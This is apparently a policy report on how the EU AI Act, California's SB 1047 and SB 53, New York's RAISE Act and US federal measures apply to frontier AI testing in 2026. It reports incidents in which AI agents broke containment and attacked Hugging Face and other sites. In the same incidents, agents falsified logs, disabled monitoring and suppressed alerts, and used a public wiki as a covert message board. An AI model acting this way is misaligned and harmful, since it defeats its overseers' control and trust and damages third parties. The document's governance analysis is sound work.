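If a court counted each of about 80 losses of control as one violation, OpenAI and its foundation, the two named defendants, would together owe about $400,000 in penalties. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, took in that much revenue roughly every three minutes in the third quarter. A court could instead count every customer OpenAI misled, which might multiply the total thousands of times. An order to hand over profits could cost even more, but the state would have to show which profits came from unsafe testing of a model that was not for sale.

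OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major developer has found. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support his factual claim, but they are a better argument for a rule covering all developers than a defence of how OpenAI ran its own tests. Pusateri also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had added, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general.

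The attorney general, however, says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. California probably has more influence over OpenAI than any other state because of the conditions it set for the company's restructuring. If his account is right, the attorney general could not get a list of incidents without going to court, even with the quarterly meetings he can demand.

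Australia's government was planning tighter control of AI by November, according to Information Age. It has less direct influence over OpenAI than California does, because OpenAI trains and tests its models outside Australia. It can regulate AI products sold to Australians, but no one in Australia had bought the agent that entered the Medicare portal.

No fine, court order or settlement over the incidents had become public by early December 2026, but California had filed its case only three weeks earlier, and complex lawsuits often take years. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a judgment may well concern testing methods that OpenAI has long since abandoned.

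### Who could have stopped the tests

OpenAI's employees made every decision in the timeline, including the good ones. They let the evaluation continue in June and restarted testing in July, but they also shut the tests down on 19 July, paused training twice and published far more about their failures than most companies would. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. The committee can halt releases, but that power alone would not have prevented the attack, because there was no release to halt.

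No outside authority took part in any of these decisions, and probably none could have. To intervene on 27 June, a regulator would have needed to know that OpenAI was running the test, hear about the alert, have staff who could interpret it, and have the legal power to order a stop. California and the European Union now require developers to report some serious AI incidents, but stopping a test also requires somebody who can act on the report.

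American authorities have used consumer protection and nuisance law, which do poorly on the five questions. These laws can apply to work before release, but mostly on the basis of what a company told the public about it or the harm it did to others. They do not require companies to notify the government promptly. They set no limit on acceptable risk, so California must persuade a judge that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate without a standard to measure them against. A judge can order a company to stop, but a state usually seeks such an order after something has gone wrong. The penalty could be trivial or very large, and a developer planning its next test cannot know which.

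The second pause did not end the problem. In October OpenAI reported that agents it was using in its own work had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and a month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, according to Boone. OpenAI's 30-minute rule depends on alerts reaching the people on call, so if an agent can switch the alerts off, the company may again learn what happened from somebody else.

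## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

American authorities responded to the 2026 incidents with laws written for other purposes. The European Union already had rules for frontier models in its AI Act, and on 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, test a model and order its developer to withdraw it from the European market. The office's powers are much less clear for a model that nobody has put on sale, such as the one mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

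### Which developers the rules reach

The AI Act became law in August 2024. The Commission first drafted it to regulate particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a commentary from the legal research institute LawAI, lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. These rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

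The strictest duties concern models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that they could seriously harm public health, safety or society across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. Few models came near the threshold when negotiators agreed on it in 2023, but frontier models now pass it easily.

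A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, so the AI Office may hear of a large training run before it ends. The developer can argue that its model is less dangerous than its training compute implies. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

Article 55 of the Act gives the developer of such a model four duties:

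- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find its weaknesses
- assess systemic risks and reduce them
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model, and the hardware that holds it, against theft and attack

### The code of practice

Article 55 is brief, so a code of practice explains how a developer can comply. Independent experts drafted the code with companies, academics and campaign groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to those with systemic risk. A company that signs the safety chapter must write a safety framework and normally give the AI Office a report on each model by the model's release. The company must consider at least four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation,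 loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the Act's duties bind them either way. Signing simplifies their dealings with the regulator. LawAI notes that the Commission has promised signatories "increased trust" and will focus on checking that they follow the code. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

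When the Commission published its first list of signatories in August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed all three chapters of the code. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list. The Commission now says that most relevant developers have signed. Meta and the Chinese developers were among the companies with the lowest grades in the AI Safety Index, so the code did not cover some of the companies with the weakest voluntary safety planning.

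### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. If they fail, it has four legal powers, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, lists by article:

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand the access needed to do so |
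| 93 | Order a developer to meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Impose a fine |

When the European Commission evaluates a model, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model), its source code and at least as much access as the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. It may appoint outside experts, but must consider any contract they have had with the developer in the previous 12 months. This requirement could count against METR and other assessors who know these models well because they have worked inside the companies.

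The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the danger is urgent and there is initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. Before imposing a fine, it must give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The better-known maximum of 7% applies to prohibited uses of AI. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. The Act uses turnover from the previous financial year, so the maximum is smaller relative to current revenue if a company is growing quickly. If this developer's revenue had since doubled to $100 billion a year, $1.5 billion would be about five and a half days' revenue.

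Using these powers takes skilled staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Earlier in the year, Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A few dozen evaluators can examine some models closely but will struggle to keep up with several developers that each release a new model every few months.

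### What it has done so far

Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack before enforcement began, and that the Commission was in talks with both OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

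Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that those requests required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Virkkunen said some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

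In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed another incident report, about agents that had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Cornelißen adds that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. On 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

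The inquiry into the summer's hacks became public in October. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirmed the requests on 25 November. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in response. A panel of independent scientists that advises the AI Office contributed some of the questions.

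As far as is publicly known, the Commission had not fined any developer or restricted any model under these rules by early December 2026. Its only formal steps so far have been to ask questions. It may still get better answers than California got with its subpoenas, because it can itself fine a company up to the same 3% of turnover for supplying incomplete or misleading information.

### How much risk is acceptable

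Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 because the model could find and exploit security flaws unknown to software makers. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* welcomed the decision but objected that nothing had required Anthropic to make it. At the time, the Commission could not have enforced the Act if Anthropic had released the model to the public.

It has been able to since August, but Just Security also criticised the substance of the rules. The Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks but does not specify by how much, by what means or how to measure the reduction. Each developer therefore decides what level of risk is acceptable, and the next one to build such a model may be less careful than Anthropic.

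Virkkunen defended the law's approach in an interview with Reuters, published by Dunya News as *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). She said lawmakers had anticipated new developments by requiring risk assessments, outside experts' involvement and continued monitoring. The code of practice also limits companies' freedom somewhat by requiring signatories to define in advance what risk they will accept, justify their criteria, leave a safety margin and proceed only if the risk is within those criteria. A fixed limit in the Act might soon have become obsolete, and regulators had no scientific consensus on which to base one.

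This is a good reason not to write a number into law, but it makes the regulator's job harder. Suppose one developer accepts a 1% yearly chance that its model will cause a catastrophe, and another accepts only 0.01%. Both could give reasons for their choice and claim to comply. The AI Office could tell the first developer that its limit was too loose, but it would have to defend that judgement in court without a published standard to support it. The Commission could reduce this problem by stating what evidence it expects for each kind of danger before a model is released.

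### Models that stay inside the company

The rules for general-purpose models apply when a developer places a model on the EU market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers say this exemption means the Act does not cover testing. If they are right, the Commission could not punish OpenAI for how it tested the internal model that attacked Hugging Face.

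Virkkunen disagrees, and told Reuters that the law covers a model's entire lifecycle. Her argument is fairly strong for a model that a company intends to sell in Europe. Some legal scholars argue that the developer of such a model must comply from the start of development, and that only enforcement must wait until launch. But OpenAI says it never intended to release the main model in the attack.

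LawAI argues that the duty to report could extend to the internal model. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, just before Hugging Face's systems were compromised. The duty covers incidents to which a model leads "directly or indirectly", so Sol's involvement could have triggered it. OpenAI would then have had to report what it knew about the internal model as well. This reading is reasonable, but it works only because a released model was also involved.

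In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) treats it as an open question whether the Act covers models that only their developer uses, and examines two arguments that it does. The first depends on what it means to place a model on the market. The Act's definitions refer to supplying something for use in the course of a commercial activity, which could include the developer's own business. The Commission's guidelines give a model "used for internal processes" as an example of one placed on the market. Pistillo concedes that this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the phrase.

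The second argument, which Pistillo finds more persuasive, has three steps:

1. A model needs software, tools and permissions before it can do research for its developer. Together they form what the Act calls an AI system.
2. A developer that lets its staff use this system has arguably put it into service, even if no customer can buy it.
3. According to recital 97, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service.

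The same recital weakens the conclusion because it exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could claim that its research is such a process. The AI Office could reply that the research produces the next model, which the company will sell. The argument also seems to require some use in the EU, so a company might avoid the rules by keeping the system and its output away from its European staff.

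The question matters because companies often use models internally for some time before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023. In spring 2026, METR estimated that the best internal models were about two months ahead of public ones, a figure that Pistillo cites. If a model is eventually sold, the AI Office can at least ask afterwards what happened during those months, but a developer pursuing recursive self-improvement might never sell its strongest model. The European Commission is aware of the issue and convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss of control and recursive self-improvement. Only the courts can settle what the Act covers, and no case has reached them yet.

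### Incidents that may go unreported

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI explains that lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the rules for models. Only harm to property might fit the Hugging Face attack, but that seems to mean damage to physical objects.

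The Commission has tried to fix this in its guidelines, which treat a serious cybersecurity breach related to a model as a serious incident. The code of practice does the same, but neither document binds a court. Both also leave unclear whether a near miss counts. If an agent broke out of its test environment and found nothing worth attacking, the escape would cause none of the four kinds of harm, but the regulator would have good reason to want to know about it.

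OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack but not an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Australian Medicare breach. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain this.

LawAI argues that regulators and courts should interpret the reporting duty in light of its purpose, which is to warn the AI Office of systemic risks. On that reading, developers would have to report attacks by their models and near misses that reveal a materially higher risk. The Commission could say so in revised guidelines, without new legislation. It could also encourage reporting by promising lenient treatment to companies that report everything, as aviation regulators do for some safety reports.

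The AI Office can already obtain information about near misses by asking for it, as it did when it requested every case in which a model had breached containment. This helps in part, but the office asked only after several incidents had made headlines. A duty to report would be most valuable when no one outside the company yet knew there was a problem.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

A week before enforcement began, the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the law firm Cooley says entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its main effect was to delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as systems that help to choose employees, grade students or assess borrowers. These rules apply to what a system is for, however powerful the model behind it. The summary in the National Law Review gives the new dates:

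| Part of the Act | New position |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Delayed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products such as medical devices, machinery and toys | Delayed to 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | Not delayed |

The Omnibus therefore did not give frontier developers more time to meet Article 55. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus banned some further uses of AI and expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement.

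Industry had asked for more. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, signed an open letter calling for a two-year pause that would also have covered general-purpose models. In September, Mario Draghi, who had written an influential report on Europe's competitiveness for the Commission, called for a pause in the high-risk rules. The Commission at first rejected any delay, but proposed the Omnibus in November. The timing suggests industry had some influence, though it does not show how much.

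The competitiveness argument is that European companies will fall behind if they must spend money on compliance that rivals elsewhere can avoid. There was also a practical case for delaying the high-risk rules. Technical standards for how to comply were not ready, and the Omnibus was partly meant to give companies time to get them, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains. A small firm that sells recruitment software, for example, could reasonably object to having to comply before the standards were ready.

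The argument is weaker for frontier models. Few European companies train models above the threshold, and American and Chinese developers that sell in the EU have the same duties. A developer may still release a model later in Europe, or not at all, which would leave European businesses with older tools. That disadvantage could be worth accepting if the rules make the models safer, but they will do so only if developers expect the Commission to enforce them.

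### The Act's answers to the five questions

The Act partly covers work before release. Developers must announce large training runs and assess their models, but it is unclear how far their duties extend to testing and to models they never sell.

Companies must report serious incidents, but the deadlines would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. A signatory to the code of practice must make its first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other serious harm. OpenAI says it discovered the attack on 19 July, so a report was due by 24 July, 11 days after the peak of the intrusion had ended. An outsider might still have helped at the time of the 27 June alert, but the alert did not clearly qualify as a serious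 incident.

The code requires companies to set their own limit on how much risk is acceptable, and the Act does not specify what that limit should be.

The Act's greatest strength is that it lets the Commission force a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. In an emergency, the Commission can do this before it has finished an investigation. However, a developer does not need permission to release a model, so the Commission has to notice the danger first. Withdrawal would also not stop the developer from using the model for research in California. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a serious risk, which might include changes to how a company tests its models, but only if the Act covers those models.

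Whether a developer would lose more than it gains by breaching the rules depends on which penalty the Commission uses. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, a fine of 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion, far less than the $7.6 billion in sales it stood to lose from three months without growth. A developer in its position might therefore rationally risk the fine to release a model on time. Exclusion from the market is a stronger threat. If the developer with $50 billion in revenue made a fifth of its sales in the EU, it would lose about $830 million for each month of exclusion, and two months would cost it more than the largest fine it could face. Claims from victims may add little to these losses, because the Act gives victims no right to damages and the Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI. If a developer keeps a model inside the company, it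 has no European sales of that model to lose, and the fine is the main remaining threat.

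## State transparency laws in California and New York

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, so the state can regulate how they develop models as well as what they sell. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have let a court stop a developer from using a dangerous model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but a year later he signed a weaker law, SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

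### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy of the bill in an online archive of AI laws, sets out duties for anyone training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million. The developer would have had to:

- write a safety protocol, and be able to shut the model down completely, before training began
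- keep the model out of use, except for training and reasonable evaluation, if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing $500 million in damage
- hire an independent auditor every year
- report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours

A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved the rules for audits. The attorney general could have sued for damages or an injunction. If a breach caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a later breach.

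Much of Silicon Valley opposed the bill, and eight of California's members of Congress intervened against it. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that it would have stifled innovation and endangered the state's place as a global hub.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model even when people used it for basic tasks. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences.

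These objections do little to explain why Newsom later signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP and also applies regardless of how a model is used. He could reply that a law with light duties doesn't need to target models as precisely as a strict one. Still, most of the provisions California dropped gave outsiders control over developers: the annual audits, the board, the ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and the large penalties.

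### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. The fuller duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

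| Duty | Who must do it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review it yearly, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Publish a report on each new model | All frontier developers, but only large ones must summarise their risk assessments | By release |
| Send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses |
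| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The revenue test spares small companies some paperwork, but it also exempts a well-funded start-up that has spent billions on training and has almost no revenue. In the two-firm illustration, a company like that has less to lose from a disaster than the other firm.

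The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

A framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of unreleased models. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them. For example, a company must explain its approach to outside assessment but does not have to hire an assessor.

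SB 53 is clearer than the EU's AI Act about models that a company uses only internally. A developer's safety framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will evade its developer's oversight. Developers must send summaries of their assessments of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services.

According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, late amendments made those summaries confidential, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. Anthropic supported the bill, while OpenAI opposed it.

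### The penalty in proportion

Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue to collect them. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but these penalties do not apply to them.

The writer Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year by July 2026. At that rate, they take in $1 million, the maximum penalty for a violation, about every five minutes. The law does not specify how to count violations, so a long breach might bring more than one maximum penalty. But even a hundred would equal less than nine hours of the two companies' revenue.

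A public finding that a company had broken its safety promises could cost it more than the penalty, especially if the finding frightened customers or investors.

### Who can safely speak up

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person at the company about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass the reports to their directors every quarter.

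A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, might not have qualified. David Robinson, who worked on safety reports at OpenAI, probably would have, but the protection does not extend to magazine essays. Embedded evaluators from METR are not the developer's employees, so they are not covered. SB 1047 would have protected all employees, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

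*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments to SB 53 for narrowing who qualifies for protection. "Illusion" is too strong for safety staff, who gain real rights. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a breach of SB 53, but neither law protects an engineer outside the safety teams who reports a danger that breaks no law.

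### The first year

An early test of the law came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company had rated high-risk for cybersecurity. The framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage at that level, and the group said OpenAI did not appear to have applied them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that a model needed these safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of whether a model could work this way.

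A second complaint, in September, was less open to dispute over wording. In May OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements, promising to assign every new model a risk tier from one to three for each of the four dangers in the EU's code of practice, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI assigned no tiers to GPT-5.6 Preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not assess loss of control.

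OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It may have assessed loss of control without publishing the result, but SB 53 requires developers to publish a summary of assessments made under their frameworks by the day of release. If OpenAI chose its four dangers to match the EU's code, California could end up enforcing a promise that OpenAI made because of European rules.

The agent incidents exposed a different weakness, the limits on what SB 53 requires companies to report. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Under SB 53, a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but nothing suggests that the attack came close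 to the law's threshold of $1 billion in damage. The law also did not cover the break-ins by models from Anthropic and Meta, or the hijacking of a German website by OpenAI's agents in May.

A developer must also report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. This applies only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents falsified logs during the Hugging Face episode, so the state could perhaps have interpreted the law broadly enough to cover this. The agents that disabled OpenAI's monitoring in the autumn seem to fit the definition more closely. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one. The Office of Emergency Services need not begin publishing anonymised summaries until January 2027.

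Even if the Hugging Face attack had qualified, the deadline would have been 3 August, 15 days after OpenAI says it discovered the attack and 13 days after it told the public. SB 1047 might have produced a much earlier warning, because its definition of an incident included a critical failure of technical controls that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The alert of 27 June, when staff found agents moving through the company's network, could have met that test. A report would then have been due by 30 June, 11 days before the attack peaked. OpenAI could have disputed whether the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage had increased, but it would have had to consider the question while there was still time to act.

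California's attorney general had announced no penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. In February, his office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The attorney general's November lawsuit cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws on its first page. SB 53 may have been little help in getting the court order he wants, because it lets him seek a penalty but not an injunction over unsafe testing.

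Both Wiener, who wrote the law, and OpenAI have called for stronger rules. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill. A spokesperson for the governor responded in an email to Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to amend the law to "expand safeguards". The request may serve OpenAI's interests, since tougher rules would also bind its rivals, but that is no reason to refuse it.

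### New York's version

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act, which then awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, noted that New York's governor can ask for amendments before signing and suggested that this might make the two laws more similar.

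The original version of New York's RAISE Act barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments based largely on California's SB 53. The amendments removed the bar on release and reduced the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

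New York's law still differs from California's SB 53 in two important ways. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days under SB 53. New York is also creating an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office will assess large developers and publish a report every year. California's Office of Emergency Services receives documents, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a company.

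The shorter deadline will help only with incidents that developers must report. If New York defines reportable incidents as narrowly as California does, an agent that breaks out of a test and injures nobody may still go unreported. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the two laws with a third in Illinois that also centres on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A federal law could override all three state laws.

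### Whether transparency is a good first step

Transparency requirements are a low-burden way to gather evidence. Developers published frameworks before SB 53, but California's legislature found that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law lets a company meet its reporting duty with the safety documents it already publishes. Records of what companies planned and what went wrong could help regulators set better rules later. MultiState called SB 53 "a small step" that gives policymakers a foundation.

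Disclosure also makes promises somewhat harder to break. A large developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publicly explain why, and it must follow the current version until it makes the change. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's conduct with its commitments only because both were public.

The main objection is that a company can comply with the law by publishing a weak plan. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law amounts to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". The law may even discourage strong plans, because a company can break it by missing the date it set for a specific test, and violations are much harder to prove if the company promised only to take appropriate measures. Nathan Calvin's complaint about Anthropic's compliance framework is consistent with this concern, though one example does not establish that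 the law caused the problem.

Without mandatory audits, California depends largely on what the companies choose to tell it. A law that lets each company write its own standard seems more likely than SB 1047 to create the false sense of security that Newsom feared from that bill.

On balance, disclosure is worth having, because it costs little and has already given outsiders something to check. Getting legislators to act on what they learn will be harder. Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The law does not require it to review the definition of "critical safety incident", even though that definition failed in 2026. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Ziosi and twelve colleagues (2026), argues that California's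 choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance around the world. If so, other governments could copy this gap too.

### What California gave up, by the five questions

| Question | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, in force |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover work before release? | Yes, from before training | Partly, through frameworks and confidential summaries on internal use |
| Does the government learn of trouble in time? | Within 72 hours, including some failures that had not yet caused harm | Usually within 15 days, and for most kinds of incident only after serious harm |
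| Does it say how much risk is too much? | "Unreasonable risk", with no number | No, each company decides |
| Can someone stop the work? | A court could, at the attorney general's request | No outsider can under this law |
| Does a breach cost more than it gains? | Possibly, with penalties tied to training costs, plus damages | Rarely, at $1 million or less per violation |

The RAISE Act will require faster reports and set higher penalties for repeat offenders, but a $3 million penalty is still only about 16 minutes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue. New York's new office could notice a weak safety plan sooner than California would, though it will not be able to order the developer to stop.

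## The White House accord and the US federal approach

California and New York acted, but as of early December 2026 no federal statute set safety rules for frontier models. The federal government relied on voluntary agreements with developers and on older laws about exports, consumer protection and its own purchases. In June 2026 it used export law to restrict Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic shut them off for every customer. In September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a safety accord that has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

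### Older laws that reach developers

The FTC is using consumer protection law to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. Criminal, procurement and export laws can also affect frontier developers, though Congress wrote none of them with frontier models in mind.

Criminal law fits the incidents of 2026 poorly. In his executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But the main computer crime statute punishes intentional access, so it suits a criminal who directs an agent better than a developer whose agent breaks out of a test.

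As a large customer, the government has leverage over AI companies, but it has used this leverage mainly to keep their models available for its own use. In February the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September. A court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation.

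On 5 June Trump also signed a memorandum on AI in national security. According to Fudan University, it gives vendors less freedom to interrupt or modify models used in national security work without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer that found a dangerous flaw in a model the military was using might therefore need permission to withdraw it.

### The attempt to override state laws

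Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt state law by statute, and some Republicans have tried twice to do so for AI. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* recounts that the House of Representatives passed a moratorium on state AI regulation in May 2025, as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In November, congressional Republicans tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill.

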